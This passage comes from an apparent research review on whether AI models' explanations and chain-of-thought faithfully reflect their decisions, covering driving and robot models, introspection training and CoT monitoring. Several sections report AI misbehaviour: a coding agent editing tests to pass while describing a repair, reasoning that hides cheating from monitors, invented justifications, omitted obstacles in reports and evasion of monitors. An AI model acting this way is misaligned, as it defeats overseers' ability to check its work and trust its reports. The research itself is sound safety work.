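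The stated intentions of a third model, ORION, fitted its movements better than those of either Alpamayo model, but this agreement was misleading because the movements depended on the text and not on its meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues took a text that made ORION brake and shuffled the words into nonsense, the planned distance fell by 0.429 metres, compared with 0.437 metres for the original text. Repeating the single word "depicts" reduced it by 0.846 metres.

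Other researchers found weaker effects in the Alpamayo models too. Manalu and colleagues edited the reasons given by four driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, and this changed the trajectories much less than blanking the cameras did. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that hiding the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that generates trajectories barely changed its driving scores. The setting may explain why Nguyen and colleagues found stronger effects. They used empty roads and simulated images unlike the model's training data, and they describe their effects as upper bounds. The text may affect the trajectory less when the camera images already show clearly what to do.

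### Selecting a robot's action at run time

Rewards encourage a model to act on its text but, as *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes, they don't guarantee it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, check each plan while the robot is working and leave the trained model unchanged. Their robot arm's model writes a plan, such as picking up a can of soup, and then generates movements until it is ready to plan again. For each new plan, their method, SEAL, works as follows:

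1. The model generates ten action sequences.
2. Each sequence runs in its own copy of a simulator.
3. GPT-4o compares images from the start and end with the plan, and judges whether the outcome fulfils it.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The judge looks at outcomes, so nobody has to convert movements into labels. A label such as "grasp" would still apply if a robot picked up the cream cheese instead of the soup, but an image of the outcome would show the mistake.

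Selection works only if the model produces at least one good sequence. If each sequence has a chance $p$ of fulfilling the plan, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ sequences does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

This is about 89% when $p = 0.2$ and $K = 10$, but it is zero when $p = 0$, however many sequences the model generates.

Wu and colleagues trained a model on their largest dataset and ran 50 trials of each task with and without selection:

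| Test | Success without selection | Success with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in a new way | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

The gain on familiar tasks may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the paper's figures for individual tasks average 91% without selection, not 89%. For a model trained on the smallest dataset, selection didn't help with new combinations. Success fell from 18% to 16%, probably because the model generated too few usable sequences.

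Checking sampled actions against the written plan seems to matter. Another method that chose among them using a learned score, without using the plan, succeeded on only 16% of new combinations, the same as a model with neither a plan nor a selection step.

The average computing time per step rose from 147 milliseconds with one sequence to 347 milliseconds with ten. Each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, but the queries run in the background and one check covers many steps. A car couldn't wait that long. By comparison, Alpamayo-R1 writes its reason and plans its trajectory in 99 milliseconds.

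The method's bigger drawback is that it needs a simulator. In these experiments, the robot was simulated too, so each copy predicted its outcome almost perfectly. The robot in effect got ten attempts at each part of a task and kept one that GPT-4o judged successful. A real robot can't undo a mistake such as dropping a mug. Wu and colleagues suggest using a learned model of the world or a digital replica of the workspace, but they didn't test either, and prediction errors would probably reduce the gains. GPT-4o also misjudged some outcomes, especially when objects were hidden or it was unclear whether the gripper was touching something.

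Selection makes the robot's actions depend on its plan even if the part that generates movements ignores the plan, because GPT-4o would accept different outcomes if the plan were different. But a plan to pick up the soup doesn't state why the robot should pick it up. And if the plan is wrong, selection makes the robot carry out the mistake more reliably.

### Rewarding the described movement and its predicted result

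Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, use a similar comparison during training, so the finished robot does not need a simulator or a judge. In their method, CoRAct, the model's text consists of numbers for how far the gripper will move and rotate, whether it will be open or closed, and where it will appear in the camera image (the waypoint).

The model first learns to write this text, generate movements and predict the next camera image from a movement. The image predictor isn't given the text, so it can't just draw the gripper at the stated waypoint.

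Zhang and colleagues then freeze this model and train a small network to steer it. The frozen model generates a movement by refining random numbers, and the network learns which starting numbers lead to better movements. For each situation, the method samples eight movements and gives each the reward

$$R = -\sum_k \lambda_k e_k + \lambda_{\text{vis}} \exp(-d/\tau)$$

Each $e_k$ is the scaled error in position, rotation or gripper state between the movement and the text. The distance $d$ is measured in pixels from the stated waypoint to the gripper's position in the predicted image. If $\tau$ were 10 pixels, the second term before weighting would be 0.61 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.14 at 20. The method subtracts the group's average reward but, unlike ordinary GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences within a group stay small.

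Adding one part at a time gave these success rates on two sets of simulated tasks:

| Text the model writes | Rewards | VLABench | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 39.2% | 68.6% |
| movement | none | 44.3% | 72.9% |
| movement and waypoint | none | 47.5% | 73.5% |
| movement and waypoint | movement | 49.3% | 74.6% |
| movement and waypoint | movement and waypoint | 51.8% | 75.5% |

Most of the improvement came from writing the text. The rewards added 4.3 points on VLABench and 2.0 on RoboCasa. Each benchmark had only about 500 trials, so gains of that size could be due to chance.

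The rewards had a clearer effect on consistency. The gripper's state matched the text in 91.8% of cases, up from 69.8%, and the average position error fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres. The waypoint error also fell, from 6.0 to 0.5 pixels, but this measures the gripper's position in the predicted image, not where it actually went.

It is harder to tell what the robot learned from the rewards, because the text in this stage came from recorded demonstrations and not from the model. A program had calculated the numbers in the text from the demonstrated movement, so any movement that matched them also resembled the demonstration. The robot could therefore earn the reward by imitating the demonstration without using the text.

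An experiment with corrected text gives better evidence of dependence. When the robot's text was wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote it:

| Task | Reward training | Success with the robot's own text | Success with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a flower | no | 24% | 52% |
| Inserting a flower | yes | 26% | 66% |
| Handling a chemistry tube | no | 22% | 40% |
| Handling a chemistry tube | yes | 30% | 52% |

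Corrections helped even without the reward training, so the robot already used its text. After that training, the gain from corrections rose from 28 to 40 points on the first task and from 18 to 22 on the second.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a real robot on three tasks, with 30 trials of each. With their model, the robot succeeded in 56.6%, 46.6% and 63.3% of trials, compared with 40.0%, 33.3% and 56.6% for the best competing model on each task. To save time, separate parts of the model predicted the numbers, and fixed rules assembled them into text. This text is easy to check only because it describes the movement and omits the reason for it.

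### A matching plan with a false cause

Suppose the driving model again writes "slow down for the pedestrian", but now plans speeds of 8.0, 6.5 and 5.0 metres per second. The program labels the trajectory "decelerate", which matches the text, so the pair passes. It would also pass if there were no pedestrian, because the program doesn't use the camera images and so can't check whether the stated reason is grounded in the scene.

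Alpamayo-R1's reward for the reason offers some protection against invented causes, because the grader receives a camera image and compares the stated cause with the annotated one. But the grading scale also gives credit for the right behaviour, and an invented pedestrian doesn't affect the consistency reward. The grader needs an annotated reason, which doesn't exist for a new scene on the road.

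*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates these failures by using Gemini to judge several links, including those between the image and the stated cause, the cause and the decision, and the decision and the trajectory. For the car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, only the link between the image and the cause would fail.

In the simulator tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the Alpamayo models mentioned things that weren't there in 3% to 21% of cases. The unfamiliar simulated images may have made this more common than on real roads. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers inserted text telling it to accelerate, it completed the route every time, so the false text was probably part of the reason it had stopped. If training makes a car follow its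 stated reasons more closely without also making them true, the car is more likely to stop in traffic for a speed bump that doesn't exist.

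## Explanations that predict the model's own behaviour

A statement such as "I braked because of the pedestrian" implies that the car would have driven on if the pedestrian had not been there. To test this prediction, an experimenter would have to remove the pedestrian from the camera images and run the model again.

This test is much easier to run on text. Suppose a chat assistant receives a question about medicine doses, along with a note that the user runs a homework club for children. It refuses and writes, "I refused because the user works with children." If that explanation is true, the assistant should answer the same question without the note. The test measures whether the refusal depends on the stated factor rather than on the text itself.

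### What a good score has to beat

Suppose a developer collects 40 of the assistant's explanations, some blaming the note and others saying that it made no difference. The developer then reruns each case without the note:

| Explanation | Decision changes | Decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The note made the difference | 7 | 5 |
| The note made no difference | 7 | 21 |

The explanations correctly predicted the model's decision in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%. But the decision stayed the same in 26 cases, so always predicting "no change" would score 65%. The difference is two cases, which could easily be chance.

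*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline. An observer predicts the model's behaviour on a related input twice, first after seeing only its original answer and then after also seeing its explanation. A faithful explanation should make the second prediction more accurate. The answer alone may already reveal a lot. For example, if an assistant refuses to explain bomb-making, anyone could guess that it would also refuse a similar request.

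Some researchers use scores on which a constant prediction earns nothing. The G-mean combines the share of real changes that the explanations catch (7 of 14) with the share of unchanged cases they get right (21 of 26):

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\tfrac{7}{14} \times \tfrac{21}{26}} \approx 0.64$$

Another option is to measure the correlation between the behaviour the explanations predict and the model's actual behaviour. It is 0.32 here, and would be 1 if every prediction were correct.

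However, the test can miss a note that was enough to trigger a refusal by itself. If the question alone was also enough, the model still refuses without the note.

### Training on a model's past behaviour

*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and reports evidence that they drew on self-knowledge that their training data didn't supply. But the models struggled to predict long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't improve their performance on related tasks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained to explain its own computations generally did so better than another model trained to explain them, even when the other model was more capable.

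The explanations used as labels in this kind of training can go out of date. A developer records what the model does with and without some factor, writes explanations to match, and fine-tunes the model on them. The fine-tuning also changes the model's behaviour, so the model may learn to describe how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this happens. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that contained a line such as "Hint: A". They ran the original model with and without the hint, then trained it to answer a further question $q$: if the hint were removed, how would the answer change? The correct reply $e$ states whether the answer would change and what it would be. The training loss is

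$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the explanations. The second penalises it for answering ordinary questions differently from the original model $p_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The model's behaviour still drifted somewhat during training, so its explanations could be compared with both its original and its current behaviour. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the training label was that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B either way. If it had only learned its labels, it would still predict a change, but if it were describing its current behaviour, it would predict none.

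On questions held out of training, the explanations matched the current model's behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5% of the time. Where the two models behaved differently, the explanations matched the current one in 79% of cases (82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals). Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, and it is surprising because none of the labels described the current model.

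Before training, the model correctly predicted its own behaviour only 14–18% of the time when shown a few examples. This baseline exaggerates the gain from training because a reply had to state the right answer as well as whether that answer would change, and in a related test the untrained model often gave the hinted answer where the format called for the other one.

#### When the coupling appears

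Without the penalty for drift, the result reversed, and explanations fitted the original model better. Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling requires labels that mostly match the model's current behaviour. To test this, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share were true of the current model. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were true, and explanations became poor at 60% or below.

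The labels could come from a different model. Qwen trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's explanations still described itself better than it described either original model, even though those explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. However, accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Other results don't fit the hypothesis. Faster training made the model drift further from its labels, which should have weakened the coupling, but the gap between the two scores widened.

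Coupling also extended to behaviour the model learned during the same training. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions about imaginary science, without explanations. It then correctly predicted the effect of a hint for 90.5% of these questions and for 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A model that hadn't learned these answers predicted this behaviour only at chance level.

All of these tests kept the same form of question. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether training on hints helps a model explain its refusals, and they list this transfer as an open problem. In the refusal experiment, changing the role turned an answer into a refusal so rarely that the model never learned to predict it. The question also names the factor to consider, so the model only has to judge whether the note about the homework club mattered, without having to pick it out first.

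### Training the reasoning to give the factor away

A supervisor usually doesn't know which factor to ask about, so the rationale itself should reveal it. Counterfactual Simulation Training, which Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, introduced, rewards reasoning that lets another model predict what the first would do on a changed input. It works as follows:

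1. A program adds a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key.
2. The model answers with and without the cue.
3. Another language model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and predicts the answer without it.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to say plainly whether the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts.
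5. Training makes the reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

A second simulator sees only the answer, and its score is the baseline for judging the explanation. In the tests with cues, this baseline stayed about the same, while the score of the simulator that read the reasoning rose sharply. The gain therefore came from the reasoning, not from answers becoming easier to guess.

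| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cues used in training, four datasets | gpt-oss-120b | G-mean up 31 to 48 points |
| Cues held out of training | Qwen3-235B-A22B | G-mean from 35% to 70% |
| Three datasets held out of training | gpt-oss-20b | G-mean up 28 to 47 points |
| Cues arguing against an option | Qwen3-235B-A22B | G-mean from 53% to 57% |
| Varied questions written by a model | gpt-oss-120b | accuracy up about 2 points |

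On one logical entailment dataset, the share of influential cues that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A model that always said a cue had influenced it would have produced many more false alarms. Telling Qwen3-235B-A22B exactly how the test worked also helped, but training beat the best prompt by 25 points.

The model still follows cues after training. In one example, a woman asks whether eating her husband's last doughnut was unacceptable, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and called the matter minor. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable. It then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before, so a reader can now see that the user's opinion decided the answer.

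Without the rewriting step, reinforcement learning with the same reward took over ten hours to reach a score that the full method reached in two. It also did worse on held-out cues, with 67% against the full method's 81%, and lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words.

The last two rows of the table show that the skill is narrow. A fake comment marking an option as incorrect influenced the model almost as often as a cue in favour of an option, but the reasoning rarely revealed this influence. For the varied questions, a language model rewrote each original question, for example to ask about the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four datasets, the small gain came from more predictable answers, not from better reasoning. Training on cues didn't help with the varied questions, and training on the varied questions didn't help with cues.

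### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Reinforcement learning can also reward the explanation without a simulator. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and record whether the model's decision changes. The model then explains its decision on the altered question. With $I = 1$ if the insertion changed the decision and $M = 1$ if the explanation mentions it, the reward is

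$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{if } M \neq I \end{cases}$$

In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he wants to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, the model answers that he wants to take credit, so its explanation should mention the secrecy. If the model had still answered that he wanted to be helpful, mentioning the secrecy would not count in the explanation's favour. The hint test, by contrast, includes only cases in which the hint had an effect, so a model could pass by mentioning every hint.

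Half of the insertions in the data changed the decision, so a model that always or never mentioned them would get a correlation of zero. The original models also scored close to zero. After training with GRPO on inserted words, Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.536 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.404. If a model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.536 means that about 77% of its explanations are right, compared with 50% for a model that always or never mentions them. For inserted opinions, Llama scored 0.664 and Qwen scored 0.607.

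The skill carried over to new datasets, with scores of up to 0.691, but hardly at all to the other kind of insertion. Llama trained on inserted words scored 0.178 on inserted opinions, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Cheah and colleagues take the Llama result as a sign that the model learned part of a general rule.

They also used SFT to teach the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. On inserted words, the correlation rose from about zero to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when asked to explain a decision, these models usually gave a generic explanation that left out the influence they could identify when asked directly. The models that Guo and colleagues trained may have the same limitation, since they also learned to answer a direct question.

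Several problems make the reinforcement-learning scores hard to interpret. The paper reports the same two opinion scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both SFT and reinforcement learning, although the two experiments measure different things. The word-matching program that detects mentions would also count "the word 'secretly' did not affect my decision" as a mention. The training labels also describe the original model. According to one passage, the evaluation uses the trained model's current decisions, but according to the list of limitations, it uses decisions recorded before training. If the second is right, a high score could mean that the explanations describe the model as it was before training. Scoring the explanations against both sets of decisions, as Guo and colleagues did, would show whether they do.

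### Matching an explanation to measured influences

Another approach estimates how much each word of the input affected the answer, then trains the model to write explanations that depend on the same words. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025; published in the ACL conference's Findings in July 2026) does this with LIME, which hides random sets of words, measures how the probability of an output changes and gives each word a score. The paper scores the words once for the answer and once for the explanation, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the words have the same order of importance in both.

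For each question, the model writes five explanations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the explanation with the highest correlation more likely and the one with the lowest correlation less likely.

For Llama-3.1-8B on common-sense questions, the average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206. This is a 13% improvement, but the rankings are still only weakly correlated. SFT on the best explanations alone lowered the correlation to 0.107, so training seems to require the bad examples too. The gain held on new datasets. After training on easy science questions, the correlation rose from 0.195 to 0.217 on a different set of common-sense questions.

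The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers measured influence using gradients instead of hiding words. The two methods agree on which explanations are best about as often as two random rankings would. They pick the same one of the five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlap by about 60%, which the researchers describe as moderate agreement. The choice of method therefore seems to determine which explanations count as faithful.

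The lists of scores also show what affected the writing of the explanation, but they don't describe its content. An explanation could depend heavily on the word "children" even if it states that the user's age was irrelevant.

#### Supporting one answer over the other

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, asked models whether reviews were genuine or fake. GPT-4 cited the same review's positive language as evidence whether it was told to argue that the review was genuine or that it was fake. A reason that supports both answers can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

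Their score measures how far an explanation $e$ moves the model towards its answer $a$ to a question $q$ and away from the alternative $\lnot a$:

$$C(e) = \log\frac{p(a \mid q, e)}{p(\lnot a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(\lnot a \mid q)}$$

Suppose a model gives "fake" a probability of 60% from the review alone. If the explanation raises this to 75%, the score is $\ln 3 - \ln 1.5 \approx 0.69$. If the explanation lowers it to 50%, the score is about −0.41, which means the explanation made the model less confident in the answer it was meant to support.

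Between 62% and 86% of explanations from three model families failed this test. DPO raised the scores by 43.1% to 292.3%. To check whether the explanations had also become more faithful, Zhao and Daumé trained a student model on the original model's answers and explanations, then had it predict answers to new reviews. Students that learned from the improved explanations did 1.5% to 9.7% better. This much smaller gain is more relevant, because an explanation can be persuasive without naming what led to the answer. The experiments all concerned fake reviews, so they don't show whether the gain would carry over to another task.

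#### From one style of explanation to another

If training teaches a model something about its own decisions, the benefit should persist when the model has to express its explanation in a different form. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested this with short texts such as "I hate waking up early." They blanked out each word in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They used that word to build three training sets. In the first, the model names the word. In the second, it returns the text with the word blanked out. In the third, it replaces the word to reverse the answer, as in "I love waking up early."

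An explanation passes if editing the text accordingly changes the model's answer. These are the results for judging sentiment:

| Explanation | Tulu-2 7B, before → after | Tulu-2 13B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 12.0% → 30.0% | 14.0% → 25.5% |
| Blank out the word | 10.2% → 27.1% | 11.0% → 20.4% |
| Replace the word | 17.3% → 24.1% | 30.3% → 59.5% |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. They remain low partly because one word seldom determines an answer. For the smaller model, even the training examples for naming a word passed only 34.2% of the time, so the model ended up close to its teacher's level. Training on correct sentiment labels instead of explanations brought little or no improvement.

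Training in one style improved the others. A model trained to name the important word also became better at blanking it out or replacing it. For one style, the gain extended to tasks outside the training data. This is better evidence of a general skill than the weak transfer between inserted words and opinions, but all three styles require finding the same word. Replacing a word is also an easier test than it looks, because changing "hate" to "love" would reverse almost any reader's judgement, regardless of how the model reached its own.

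### Predicting a decision without reporting its cause

A model could pass a counterfactual test without keeping any record of why it acted. When someone asks what it would have done without the note about the homework club, it can work out how it would answer the question without the note and compare that with the answer it gave. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this objection to *Looking Inward*, whose results are consistent with a model simulating itself.

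On one account, introspection in the strong sense has two requirements. The report must use information about the model's internal states that isn't available from the input, and the model must represent those states as its own instead of just being affected by them. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number gets too large. Its reports could be reliable even though nothing in the system monitors anything.

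Singh and colleagues' experiments show that earlier studies often failed to meet even the first requirement. In one such study, models had to predict which of three groups an example belonged to, where the groups came from the model's internal states. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time on one version of this task, compared with 50% for a simple classifier that saw only two names from the input and none of the model's later processing. But the experiments tested models without special training for these reports, so they don't directly refute the methods in this section.

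Guo and colleagues have good evidence against the objection that the input alone is enough to predict the model's behaviour. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the already trained model, and it matched that model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% when the trained model explained itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks.

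The other requirement is harder to meet. Guo and colleagues copied activations from one question to another, and copies that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the drift penalty and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the model uses much of the same machinery to produce its answer and to explain it. But self-simulation would also reuse that machinery, so the result is as consistent with self-simulation as with introspection. For the answer the model would give without the hint, the link appeared in only one direction of copying, and they can't explain why. They say they don't claim that the model is aware of its own thinking.

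Self-simulation may be good enough for someone supervising the assistant. If the model correctly predicts that it would have answered without the note, then its refusal did depend on the note, regardless of how it made the prediction. But this doesn't show which part of the note mattered. The assistant may have reacted to the word "children", to the mention of a school subject or to the presence of any note at all, and deleting the whole note would have the same effect in each case. To separate these causes, an experimenter could change "children" to "adults" and see whether the assistant still refuses. An explanation that identifies the real cause should help predict the results of such changes, but Counterfactual Simulation Training gained only about two points on varied questions of this kind.

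## What training on the explanation text does to its honesty

Most of the training methods described so far change what a model writes by scoring its text. The score depends on the text and perhaps the action, but not on how the model arrived at either. A model's score can therefore rise even if its explanation becomes less truthful. OpenAI now advises developers not to show a model's reasoning to automated graders during reinforcement learning, which would rule out many consistency rewards.

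### How a penalty can hide misbehaviour

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and a test checks the result. The agent can repair the code, or it can cheat by editing the test so that it always passes. Passing earns 1. A monitor reads the reasoning and deducts 1 if the text reveals cheating. Four attempts under GRPO might look like this:

| Attempt | Test | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
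| Repairs the code | passes | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Tries to repair the code | fails | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Edits the test and says so | passes | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Edits the test but writes about a repair | passes | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The developer wanted less cheating, but the model can avoid the penalty just by leaving the cheating out of its text. The training update then reinforces hidden cheating exactly as much as it reinforces a real repair.

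Whether an honest attempt gets more reward than hidden cheating depends on the task and the monitor. If an honest attempt passes with probability $p$, and the monitor catches hidden cheating with probability $q$, the expected reward is $p$ for the honest attempt and $1-q$ for cheating. An agent that can repair only 20% of bugs will therefore get more reward on average from hidden cheating if the monitor catches less than 80% of it.

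In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised reasoning that revealed misbehaviour, and found misbehaviour that no longer showed in the text. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) cites their work as evidence that rewarding or penalising the trustworthiness of reasoning can lead to obfuscation, where the misbehaviour continues but the text conceals it.

Obfuscation is probably easiest when the cheating takes little thought. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal an intention to cheat when cheating takes many steps of reasoning, but frequently omit it in simpler cases. An agent hardly needs a written plan to edit one test, so it loses nothing by leaving the plan out.

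A reward can also produce false explanations even when nobody scores the text. In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. Exame reports that the models often invented arguments for these answers instead of mentioning the hints. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the models did not mention exploiting the reward, even though they had not been trained against a monitor. Leaving the reasoning ungraded therefore removes one cause of dishonest text, but not all.

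*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* distinguishes unfaithful reasoning from motivated reasoning, which leans towards a conclusion fixed in advance. If training has biased the reasoning itself towards the hinted answer, an invented argument may report that reasoning accurately. Both would mislead a supervisor, but a method that only makes the text more faithful would leave the bias in place.

The most direct comparison is in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). It reports that models rewarded only for outcomes mentioned the cues that influenced them more reliably than models whose rewards also scored their reasoning. The survey calls this measure narrow, and naming a cue is only one part of an honest explanation.

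### A reward model that prefers silence

Preference training can discourage honest admissions even if nobody intends to penalise them. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. They then scored its responses with a reward model, a network trained on examples of preferred and rejected responses to score text. Correct answers scored well, but lower when the reasoning admitted using the book. The reward model receives only the text, so it can't distinguish solving a problem from silently copying the solution.

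In another setting, the model chose between "his" and "her" in sentences about people such as a toolmaker and a client. Its instructions were not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

The researchers tested whether the model used the forbidden cue by replacing the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and running the model again. They called an explanation unfaithful if it didn't mention the cue and the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present. The model was 18.1 percentage points more accurate with the solution than without it, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

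They next trained the model with DPO, pairing the responses that the reward model ranked highest and lowest out of ten for each question. These are the shares of unfaithful explanations when the model answers by majority vote over 16 samples:

| Training | Math book | Gender stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| DPO with the 8B reward model | 34.0% | 9.8% |
| Same, with influence disclosed | 31.6% | 3.9% |
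| DPO with the 27B reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Same, with influence disclosed | 32.5% | 11.7% |

Preference training made unfaithful explanations more common in three of the four comparisons. When the model gave only its most likely answer, the rise on algebra was smaller, from 24.8% to 25.7% or 27.2%.

Some of these cases are probably measurement errors. Before DPO, the model was right only with the solution and didn't acknowledge it in 24.8% of single answers, yet the solution raised accuracy by only 18.1 points. The model must therefore have solved at least 6.7% of the problems only without the solution. Swapping part of the prompt evidently changes some answers for unrelated reasons, and the measure can count these changes as hidden use of the solution.

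The rows marked "influence disclosed" show the results of the researchers' remedy. If removing the cue changes a correct or stereotyped answer, they add a sentence to the response admitting that the model used the cue before the reward model scores it. The reward model already penalizes such admissions, so omitting one no longer raises the score. This more than halved unfaithful explanations in the gender setting but helped only slightly with algebra, where the rate stayed above the original 27.2%. A simpler version adds the sentence whenever removing the cue changes the answer, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. With the larger reward model, it left 35.2% of algebra explanations unfaithful, slightly more than DPO without disclosure.

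Ferreira and colleagues add the sentence whether or not the model has already admitted using the cue, so the remedy rewards admitting it no more than leaving it out. The model mainly learns to stop using the cue, which is what the developer wants when the cue is forbidden. But if the model should both use and report the information, as a medical assistant should with a patient's allergy, this training would tend to teach it not to use the information. The developer also has to know in advance which cue to remove.

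### Grading the reasoning by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its automated graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, had seen models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found the error by scanning earlier runs with a new system it had built to detect such training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside assessment of the disclosure. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing their reasoning in 8% of episodes.

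OpenAI found no measurable harm. Graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but didn't repeat the much more relevant run for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

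Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the error. The remaining concern is about rare statements that the tests could miss. If a model mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its reward only in those, this would happen in 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts overall (the review's figure is ten times too high because of an arithmetic mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same.

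Even a share this small can involve a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At 1.5 in 100,000, the penalty would have applied to about 150 million tokens. OpenAI tested how much pressure it takes to change reasoning, and nearly all of these experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accident affected. But they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and a rare admission could disappear sooner. The reviewer puts the chance that the models learned to suppress worrying statements at about 3%. A model that stopped mentioning a bad goal might still reveal a harmful action while planning it, so the larger loss would be early evidence of the goal.

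#### OpenAI's advice on graders

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines also recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. This advice covers only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes it as an early set of practices that it expects to change.

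Monitors can still read the reasoning, as long as what they find doesn't affect the reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment.

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. An earlier OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But OpenAI later reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's documentation for the successor, which was even better at evading monitors in some tests and more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

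These comparisons don't identify a cause. Besides direct grading, Redwood Research points to two possible causes. Rewards for a model's visible outputs can also affect its reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning on an earlier model's outputs can pass on that model's faults. Extra reasoning doesn't always help a monitor. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, which Exame reported, the monitor missed more violations when it also read the full reasoning.

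### The conflict with consistency rewards

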